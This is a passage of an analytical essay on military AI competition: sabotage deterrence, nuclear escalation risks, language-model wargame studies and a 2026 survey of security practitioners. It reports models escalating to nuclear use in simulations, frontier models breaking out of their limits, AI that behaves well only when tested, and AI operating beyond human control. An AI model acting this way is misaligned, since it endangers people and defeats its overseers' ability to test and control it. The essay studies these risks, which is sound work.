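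The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American superintelligence is a smaller risk than nuclear war, in which case the threat of sabotage wouldn't be credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND fears the opposite mistake, that each country will watch the other so nervously that it attacks on weak evidence. He and two colleagues had earlier called this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

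Mazarr also thinks that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards. MAD was stable because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD. They say it is about prevention, and is more like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. But China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

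Even successful sabotage might only delay a rival's AI program. MIRI's essay estimates that the Stuxnet computer worm damaged only about 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. A country that stopped voluntarily would lose its program, roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope the program survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined rival. States could direct their threats at the riskiest methods, giving the rival a reason to use safer ones, and the rival would have to spend money on protection that could have gone into research.

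Delaney, one of the critics, later estimated the prediction's probability in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. His figures also imply about a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down, which is probably the outcome most likely to lead to a major war. These estimates are one person's judgments, and raising each of the three by ten percentage points would increase the 25% to 39%.

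Under MAIM, states should leave data centers somewhat vulnerable, because a fortified project looks like a bid for dominance. Mazarr would instead harden and disperse them so that nobody is tempted to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Hardening a data center makes it safer from attack, but also harder for a worried rival to stop. Which effect is larger depends on whether the rival believes it is about to lose everything.

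### When safety helps a competitor

All of this assumes that safety slows a competitor down, but often it doesn't. An army that wants to win has good reason to fix a drone that attacks its own troops. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raised this objection to Armstrong's model, arguing that teams need some safety for their systems to be effective at all.

Brian Jackson of RAND makes a broader version of the argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), which is about AI across the whole economy rather than weapons in particular. He argues that a country benefits from AI only to the extent that the gains exceed the harm from accidents and misuse, so managing risk is part of competing.

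*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which participants who skip precautions move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. The more often they skip precautions, the more likely a setback becomes. The harm falls on the participant who took the risk, while in Armstrong's model a disaster harms everyone.

Real accidents can harm both the army that causes them and other people, and the army's share of the harm affects whether it takes the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a test saves an army time worth 5 units but creates a 10% chance of an accident that does 100 units of harm. If the army bears all of the harm, its expected loss from skipping the test is 10 units, so it runs the test. If 70% of the harm falls on other people, the army's expected loss is only 3 units, so it skips the test.

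Self-interest is most likely to get a fault fixed when the fault shows up often and hurts the system's owner. It is less likely to do so when the fault appears only in a rare crisis, which peacetime use may never reveal, or when an AI system behaves well whenever somebody is testing it. Even large private losses don't always make people careful. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites Boeing, which put an inadequately tested flight system into an airliner while competing with Airbus. Two crashes killed 346 people and badly damaged the company.

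### Whether a lead buys safety

Armstrong's formula implies that a larger lead makes the leader safer. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.25, while a lead of 0.8 allows total safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument for keeping the United States well ahead of China. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could use some of that time for safety, while one with a two-month lead would have no time to spare.

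The formula describes how much caution a lead allows, but not the effort to gain that lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that speeds up to get ahead may gain no lead while everyone develops AI faster. And if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about sabotage, a lead large enough to allow caution may also provoke an attack.

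The leader also has to worry about its closest rival, which may be domestic. An American company might be ahead of China by 0.5 but ahead of another American company by only 0.1. At an enmity of 0.8 with either rival, the lead over China would allow a safety level of about 0.63, but the lead over the other company would allow only 0.125. American companies may mind losing to each other less than losing to China, but even if the enmity between them were 0.2, the leader's safety level would reach only 0.5. An American lead over China would improve safety more if the leading American companies also agreed not to race each other.

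## How military AI could lead to accidental or nuclear war

Lohn and Geist (2018) argued in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a nuclear weapon. Automated weapons could start a battle before commanders understand what is happening. Leaders could believe a false warning from software. AI surveillance could make a government so afraid of losing its nuclear weapons that it uses them early or hands the launch decision to someone else. Any of this could happen without superintelligence if an army relies on AI that sometimes makes mistakes, and competition gives armies a reason to use AI before they have finished testing it.

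### Weapons that react faster than commanders

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, described the danger of weapons that react at machine speed in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Suppose that North and South, the two states from the earlier examples, send swarms of armed drones to a disputed strait. Each has programmed its swarm to return fire at once, because a swarm that waits for an officer's permission might be destroyed first. One of North's drones mistakes a glint of sunlight for a missile launch and fires. South's swarm fires back, and within a minute both navies have lost ships, although neither government decided to fight.

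Testing can't rule this out. North can test its own software thoroughly, but how the two swarms behave together also depends on South's software, which South keeps secret.

Altmann and Sauer compare such a battle to the "flash crashes" that automated trading can produce in financial markets. In May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre, who calls the military equivalent a "flash war", points out that no outside authority could pause a war.

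The speed of machines better explains how a war could start than why it would turn nuclear. After a minute of fighting between drones, governments might have hours or days to find out what happened, and one of them could apologize or pay compensation. For the fighting to turn nuclear, leaders would normally have to mistake the incident for a deliberate attack, retaliate, and keep escalating.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that autonomous weapons could very quickly knock out a country's command systems or even its nuclear weapons. A drone that hunts submarines, for example, might sink one that carries nuclear missiles. The country that lost the submarine would then wonder whether the attack was the start of an attempt to disarm it.

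### A false warning that people believe

Nuclear warning systems produced false alarms long before modern AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

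Petrov distrusted the machine, but automation bias makes people too ready to trust automated systems, especially when they have little time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defense batteries mistook a British jet and a US Navy jet for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later noted that the Army had trained the crews to trust the system's software.

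How much an officer should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. As an invented example, suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 10,000, only about 9% of alarms are real. If a severe crisis raises that chance to 1 in 100, about 91% are. The officer has to judge within minutes how bad the crisis is, and anyone who already expects an attack will find the alarm convincing.

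If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about half of all alarms on ordinary days would still be false. But false alarms would happen once every 27 years instead of once every three, so most officers would never have seen one. They would have no practice in doubting a system they had good reason to trust.

James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* (2023) adds the problem of machine reasoning that people can't inspect. In Payne's summary of the argument in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), less time to decide and opaque reasoning could together undermine the careful signaling that keeps nuclear rivals from attacking each other. A government that pulls back its bombers to calm a crisis needs the other side to notice and understand why. If software interprets the move and nobody can check how, the other side may miss or misunderstand the signal.

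An AI system's output could also reach nuclear decision-makers indirectly. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a plan to link sensors and commanders across all the armed forces, relies on AI to analyze incoming information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to connect JADC2 with nuclear command and control. Software might then filter and rank the evidence before a president sees it.

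### Fear of losing nuclear weapons in a surprise attack

Nuclear deterrence works only if enough of a country's weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate, so nuclear states hide some of their weapons in submarines and on trucks that keep moving. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI could make these weapons much easier to find, which would make a first strike less risky for the attacker.

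Experts disagree about whether AI could enable a state to track and target its rival's nuclear launchers. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), which considers the period up to 2040, describes three workshops with AI and nuclear specialists. One group, made up mostly of nuclear-security experts, concluded that it could. Another, which included a prominent expert on AI that generates realistic fakes, thought a state could protect its launchers by feeding the tracking system misleading data. Participants in a later workshop suggested attacking the system's sensors and communications instead of its AI.

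Even very accurate tracking could leave some launchers intact. Suppose South has 100 mobile launchers and North has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the errors are independent, North has only about a 37% chance of destroying all 100. The roughly 63% chance that at least one survives ought to deter a sane government.

The same numbers look much worse to South, which used to count on nearly 100 launchers surviving and can now expect one. Its leaders can't be sure that the prospect of losing a single city would deter North. South may also overestimate North's tracking system, since North keeps the system's real performance secret. Geist and Lohn say that a tracking system only has to seem capable to be destabilizing. They add that a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that already does, perhaps because the threatened state would still have time to act.

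South could respond by preparing to launch at the first sign of an attack, which *Against racing to AGI* describes as inching toward "hair-trigger alert". South could also let local commanders or a machine launch if its leaders were killed or cut off. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter for this purpose. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people less control. A frightened government might therefore automate for sensible reasons and also create a new way for a war to start by mistake.

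A country that fears losing its ability to retaliate could also build new weapons. Geist and Lohn discuss Status-6, a partly self-steering Russian underwater drone designed to carry a huge nuclear warhead across the ocean. They see it as a response to Russian fears about American missile defenses and the United States' ability to target Russia's nuclear forces. The drone might reassure Russia that it could still retaliate, but it could be hard to recall because communicating with a drone deep under water is difficult.

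These dangers are worse in combination. A government that fears losing its launchers thinks an attack is more likely, so it is more willing to believe an alarm. If drones have just sunk one of its submarines, it may believe even a poor warning system.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't experiment on real nuclear crises, so they have put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into simulated ones. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Kenneth Payne of King's College London said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But he pointed out that the models already advise human strategists.

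In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in simulated games. In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios. All five tended to build up their armed forces, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and several escalated suddenly.

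Nuclear attacks were rare in all but one model. They made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the scenario without an initial conflict, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one in any scenario. But they made up about 7% of actions for a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. One explanation it generated was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. They gave some of the countries conflicting goals, and all five models are now obsolete.

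That study had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised a US president in a crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they decided what to do after the weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams of experts.

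The models' choices resembled the experts' overall but differed on some actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. All three were more likely than the experts to choose the cautious option of holding fire unless fired upon. But when the researchers added the president's priorities, including avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no detectable difference to any model's choices.

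The human teams also faced the kind of accident that Altmann and Sauer worry about, a misfire between the two moves. Of the teams that had been aggressive in the first move, 94% were aggressive again after the misfire. So were 65% of those that had tried to calm things down. Describing the AI weapon as accurate or inaccurate had no detectable effect on the experts' recommendations. With only 48 teams, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but it gives little reason to assume that experts will adjust their plans to the software's reliability.

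### Payne's nuclear games

Payne's 2026 study drew far more public attention. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total.

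In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines mattered a great deal, at least for GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so Payne can't completely separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have made it look far more restrained than it was.

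Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the game's accident rule raised to all-out nuclear war. The rule gave any nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of moving one to three steps up the escalation scale. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that accidents in the game could only cause escalation. In reality, an order might fail to arrive or a missile might fail to launch.

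The scoring is a bigger problem for applying the results to real wars. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a player could destroy its rival and win. Escalating was therefore a reasonable way for a model to win.

The headline figure of 95% is also easy to misread. It is the share of games that included at least one nuclear attack, not the share of decisions that were nuclear attacks. An average game had about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision independently had a 9% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 95% of games would include at least one. A 9% rate would still be alarming, but it is far lower than the 95% a reader might assume.

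### Why the same model can look cautious or reckless

Two later studies help show how much the results depend on the game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 escalation scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, along with 75 on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They asked eight models to choose from a short list of options and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models chose threats much more often, 8 to 22% of the time depending on the model.

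In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models as advisers in the last round of a board game. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, against a rival that couldn't retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions never mentioned civilians or ethics. Five models launched in most runs under every condition.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, although not always with the same settings.

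| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice in a realistic crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Many turns, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Many turns with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One choice, with no possible retaliation | 93 to 100% of answers |

A model has more chances to use nuclear weapons in a game than in a single answer, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the results vary too widely to support a general claim about how willing GPT-5.2 is to start a nuclear war.

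Smaller changes can also affect what models recommend. In one of Touchent's scenarios, where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. But the models' answers often varied even when only the order of the options changed. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

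This instability is probably the most useful finding for armed forces, because a commander who asks a model for advice only once can't see that the answer might have been quite different a minute later.

The games are much weaker evidence about how a real war would unfold. Panda and Reddie (2026), two specialists in nuclear policy and wargaming, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models produce data about language models, whereas wargames exist to study human judgment. They aren't surprised that the models escalate, because published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and their private doubts rarely end up in training data.

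Armed forces would also add their own instructions, documents and tools to these models, and people would decide what to do with the answers. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human answers to compare with the models'. Games played only by machines can't directly test automation bias. A more informative experiment would give some officers AI advice in a simulated crisis and others none, and test whether the advice changed what they did.

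### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

One reason for calm is that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have committed in some form to human control over nuclear use, according to Jensen and colleagues. Such a commitment would prevent a machine from launching nuclear weapons on its own, but a person could still launch them because of a machine's mistake, and a government could still panic about its submarines.

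Some experts at RAND's workshops, whom Geist and Lohn call "Complacents", doubted that AI would become good enough at the dangerous tasks. Others stressed how easily an opponent could deceive an AI system. Deception strengthens deterrence when it protects launchers from a tracking system, but it could start a war if it fooled a warning system.

Geist and Lohn suggest that a proven AI adviser could also make human errors less likely and give each side a clearer view of what the other is doing. In the earlier example, an AI system that made false alarms ten times rarer would give leaders far fewer chances to start a war by mistake, but the overall risk would also depend on how they treated the remaining alarms. If an officer who used to dismiss nine false alarms in ten now believed every one, the danger would stay about the same.

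The LessWrong critic of Payne's study proposes giving AI a veto, so that it could block an escalation but never start one. But a rival that could hack the veto, or predict when it would apply, might think it could attack without facing retaliation. Limiting the veto to first use would reduce this risk, provided the software could reliably tell a first strike from a response to one.

Treaty verification looks more promising. Participants in one RAND workshop thought AI could help check whether states were keeping their arms control promises, and one group suggested that an AI system might eventually judge violations without human input. But the satellite images used for verification could also help an attacker. States could share enough information for inspectors to count a country's launchers without revealing their current locations, which an attacker would need.

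Despite their faults, simulations could also help prevent accidental escalation. Lamparth and colleagues note that language models could let governments test many more ways of avoiding it than would be practical with human players. Their own results are a reason to check any promising idea with people before relying on it.

### Nuclear war and human extinction

A nuclear war started by AI would be a catastrophe by almost any definition, but it probably wouldn't kill everyone. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. The study analyzed scenarios, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes it as a set of wargames.

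Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, wrote about the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* In the nuclear scenario, an AI system gains control of all the world's warheads, which number more than 12,000. Vermeer thinks people are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions to kill them all, and that some would most likely survive the fallout and the cooling caused by smoke. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers considered pandemics a bigger extinction threat than nuclear war.

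According to The Sociable, the study found that AI could still do enormous damage if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. An accidental war could start without anyone programming AI to do damage, for example if a drone misread a flash of light or an officer believed a faulty alarm.

RAND's conclusion therefore provides little evidence about how likely an AI-related nuclear war is. Such a war could kill enough people to pass the threshold in the practitioner survey, and perhaps even the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's poll, and still leave billions alive.

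## What US national security practitioners believe

In 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. Most of them expect AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. They disagree far more about how likely a catastrophe is and whether their country should slow down.

### Who took part

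IST sent 350 invitations and collected answers from April 30 to July 15, 2026. Of the 111 people who completed the survey, 87% had current or past experience working for the US government, with a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals, diplomats and intelligence officials. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the Defense Department and 36% in the State Department.

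The researchers recruited people through their professional networks and asked them to suggest others. This is a practical way to reach senior officials, but the results describe only these 111 people, not the whole national security community. About 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and practitioners who seldom think about AI had little chance of being invited.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they probably reached too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. Such people can include both those who fear AI and officials who want the Pentagon to adopt it faster, so it is hard to say which way the recruitment biased the results.

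The Future of Life Institute, which funded the work, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its funders don't determine its conclusions, but a funder's interests can still affect which questions a survey includes.

The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed one of the summer's incidents in which frontier models broke out of their limits. In the survey's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the answers.

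### Conflict with China and the speed of war

IST asked whether AI would raise or reduce escalation risks between the United States and China. Of the respondents, 54% said it would raise them, 7% said it would reduce them, and 27% were uncertain. Most of the remaining 12% thought the effect would depend on things like how the countries use AI and which one is ahead. Even with a random sample of 111 people, the 54% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so it might not be a true majority. But the gap between 54% and 7% is far too large to be due to sampling error.

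The question didn't cover how much the risk would rise, or whether the escalation would stop at a naval skirmish or reach nuclear war. It also didn't mention a race, so a respondent might have answered "raise" because of deepfakes or cyberattacks, which could worsen a crisis even if neither country were racing to build AI.

On another question, about how AI would reshape conflict, only 23% of respondents chose new conflict between great powers, while 32% were unsure, 19% expected more frequent regional conflicts, and 15% expected no significant change. So more than half of those who think AI will raise the risk of escalation with China must have chosen a different answer. They may think AI makes a US-China war more likely without seeing that as its main effect on war.

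The respondents also ranked their top three concerns about AI in the armed forces. The leading concern, which 62% put in their top three, was that AI would speed up military decisions until human commanders couldn't keep up. By average rank, weapons that kill without human authorization came second and the erosion of American technological superiority by an adversary's AI came third. Software failures that start an unintended escalation ranked lower. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have favored those listed first.

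Requiring a person to approve more decisions would ease the worry about speed but add to the worry about falling behind. Many of the practitioners seem to have both worries, as North's generals would in the earlier example.

When IST asked about threats from AI to US national security in general, 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries, such as making biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Only 39% chose people gradually handing over control to AI. Fear of an enemy's AI can be a reason to race or to worry about racing, so these rankings don't show which policy a respondent prefers.

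### Nuclear weapons

Only 42 respondents, mostly defense and weapons experts, chose to answer the survey's nuclear section, which covered AI in nuclear command and control (NC3). Of these, 72% were at least moderately concerned that competition over AI in NC3 would intensify an arms race. This was the survey's most direct question about military competition, but it did not cover the war that might follow. Even a random sample of 42 people would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

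Half of the practitioners thought the risks of putting current or near-term AI into nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) outweigh the benefits, including 29% who thought they clearly do. Another 21% viewed it positively, and 29% were neutral or had mixed feelings. They had some trust in current AI for protective functions but almost none for command authority. Some said they might trust a model whose reasoning an engineer can trace, but not a language model, because someone would have to check its every output and nobody would have time for that in a nuclear crisis.

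Respondents' top three AI-related risks to nuclear weapons systems included mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations (62%), automation bias under time pressure (62%), and AI whose workings people can't see or interpret (52%). Lohn and Geist and other analysts have raised much the same fears about false warnings. In written answers, respondents mostly feared an unintended nuclear war. One worried about "making AI a single point of failure in warning". Others worried that a weaker nuclear state might build an automated system to retaliate after its leaders were dead, and that the system would malfunction.

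On arms control, 72% of respondents supported confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about how each country uses AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Using AI to help verify treaties had 59% support, and several respondents named it as AI's most likely benefit for arms control. Only 26% supported relying on informal norms alone. Almost nobody thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

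### Loss of control and catastrophe

The median respondent put the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and they clustered toward the two ends, so relatively few people gave an answer near the median. Still, 87% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

The Institute for Security and Technology misreported this result in its press release, which says that "33% expected that scenario". The 33% is the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected the scenario. If "expected" means giving a probability above 50%, between a quarter and a half of respondents expected it, because a quarter of the answers were 75% or higher and half were 33% or lower.

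The press release also describes the scenario as AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave out that condition when they report the result. The condition matters a lot because a model that escapes from a test for an afternoon is outside human control in a loose sense, but people can still shut it down.

The respondents gave much lower probabilities for a catastrophe, which IST defined as AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. Twenty-six percent put the probability at 10% or higher, and 40% put it at 5% or higher. Most put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%.

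Someone who answers 33% for loss of control and 5% for a catastrophe must think that loss of control, if it happened, would have at most about a 15% chance of killing more than 10 million people by 2050. Many respondents apparently had something milder in mind than AI taking over the world, or expected people to limit the damage.

The catastrophe question covers every way AI could cause mass death, including an engineered pandemic released by terrorists, not only military competition. Respondents may well have had such a pandemic in mind, since 70% of the 25 who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons thought AI was already making bioweapons meaningfully easier to develop, or would within three years. If respondents were consistent, at most 26% of them could put the chance of a catastrophe from military competition alone at 10% or more, and the true share is probably smaller.

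Practitioners' probabilities are better evidence of how worried they are than of how large the danger is, because their knowledge of armies and crises doesn't necessarily make them good at forecasting AI. IST also asked for the years by which advanced AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Seventeen respondents gave years in an impossible order, such as an earlier year for a 50% chance than for a 10% chance. Several respondents complained in written answers that their own community lacks technical expertise, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

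### How 61% came to see the risk as too high

IST's most prominent finding was that 61% of respondents rated the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. The researchers compared each respondent's risk estimate for 2050 with how much catastrophic risk that person said society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

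Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions.

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61% is therefore 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. The other 55 didn't answer both questions. If they had, the figure for the whole group could have been anywhere from 31% to 80%, and people who won't put a number on acceptable risk may well have different views from the rest.

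Even if the 56 respondents had been a random sample, a 61% result wouldn't establish that a majority of practitioners think the risk is at or above their limit. The standard error would be the square root of 0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 56, or about 6.5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, which gives a range from 48% to 74%. IST's sample wasn't random, which adds error that no formula can measure.

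The nine people in the middle row are also hard to classify. Respondents chose from ranges such as 1% to under 5%, so someone who thinks the risk is 1% and would accept 4% falls in the same range on both questions. Whether to count these nine as worried also depends on what the limit means. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call it the maximum risk that society should accept, so a risk equal to the limit would be acceptable. But a chart caption describes it as a level that would make pursuing AI leadership unacceptable, which means a risk at that level would be too high.

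Without those nine, 25 people think the risk exceeds their threshold and 22 think it is below it. If two of the 25 had changed their minds, those who find the risk acceptable would have been the larger group. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their discussion and in a chart title that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their threshold, but their own figure is 45%.

The comparison shows that many informed people support, or at least tolerate, a national effort that they consider too dangerous by their own standard. But the question was about leadership in AI as a whole, so a respondent could think the risk was too high and blame careless companies, without thinking of China or the armed forces.

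### Racing, restraint and safeguards

IST asked respondents how they would balance speed and safety in AI development. The most popular answer was a "balanced" approach, with 38%, while 32% favored safety and 29% favored speed. In their foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, describe this as a tilt toward caution, but the difference between 32% and 29% is about three people. The strong preferences are better evidence of a tilt, since 12% strongly prioritized safety and only 2% strongly prioritized speed.

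"Balanced" is an ambiguous answer because the question didn't say what the United States would have to give up. Someone who wants both more testing and a bigger lead over China could choose it without deciding which matters more. The written answers show sharper disagreement. Some respondents stressed winning the competition, and one complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk". Others wanted to move resources into arms control even if American AI became less capable as a result. Another thought the US-China contest at the frontier was a distraction, and that it mattered more whose models other countries' governments and armies would come to depend on.

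The respondents were more united about which systems to build. Given four combinations of autonomy and generality, only 10% wanted to prioritize AI that is both highly autonomous and general-purpose. Leading AI companies are trying to build this kind of AI in the race to superintelligence, so many practitioners may want to lead in AI without wanting the systems that race is meant to produce.

On arms control, 61% said the United States should pursue agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10% were opposed and 17% were uncertain. Fourteen people gave other answers, mostly conditional support. Some doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement, and others wanted non-binding norms first. The question was about weapons, so it doesn't measure support for a treaty to limit frontier AI.

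Only 44% of the same people rated international coordination as an effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe, the lowest figure for any safeguard on the list. This is consistent with their support for arms control, since a person can think an agreement is worth seeking and also think it will probably fail.

The survey report gives two sets of figures for other safeguards, both of which put testing and evaluation ahead of technical safeguards. In the detailed findings, 74% rated testing and evaluation at four or five on a five-point scale of effectiveness, and 69% rated technical safeguards that highly. In the summary at the start of the same chapter, the figures are 79% and 74%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they may have counted "unsure" answers in one place and not the other. Removing 6 or 7% of the answers would be enough to produce the gap.

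More than a third of respondents were "extremely concerned" about the lack of international norms for military AI, but none gave that rating to any other diplomatic risk on the list. Opinions rarely divide so neatly, so a fault in the survey form or the data could explain the result.

### Red lines

The practitioners agreed most about what AI should never do. IST listed possible red lines to prevent escalation or large-scale harm and asked the practitioners which ones they would propose.

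| Proposed red line | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| People, not AI, must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control NC3 autonomously | 89% |
| AI must not start military actions that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of military operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorization | 56% |
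| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Respondents agreed most on the red lines that would require the United States to give up the least. American policy already keeps AI out of launch decisions, and no general is asking to change that. With a ban on autonomous killing, the United States would give up far more, because Russia and Ukraine are already fighting with increasingly autonomous drones. That may be why only 56% chose the ban, even though weapons that kill without authorization ranked second among respondents' military concerns. Those who didn't choose a red line may also have thought it was too vague or impossible to enforce, rather than wanting to permit the practice.

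The most popular red line wouldn't stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false AI warning, and neither would the commitments that most nuclear-armed states have already made. Several bills in Congress would put similar limits into law.

### What military officers think

IST's respondents included retired generals, but IST didn't report officers' answers separately. Other researchers have surveyed serving officers and cadets, mostly about whether they trust military AI. None of these researchers asked how likely a catastrophe is, so IST's 26% can't be compared with a figure for officers.

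Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, ran two experiments in October 2023 with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko 2023) describes the first. Officers read about an AI system used either on the battlefield or for strategy, overseen by either a person or a machine, while a comparison group read a version without these details.

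The officers had the least trust in AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust in it was 18.8% lower than the comparison group's, compared with 10.5% lower for strategic AI under human oversight. This fits the NC3 results, in which trust fell sharply for command authority.

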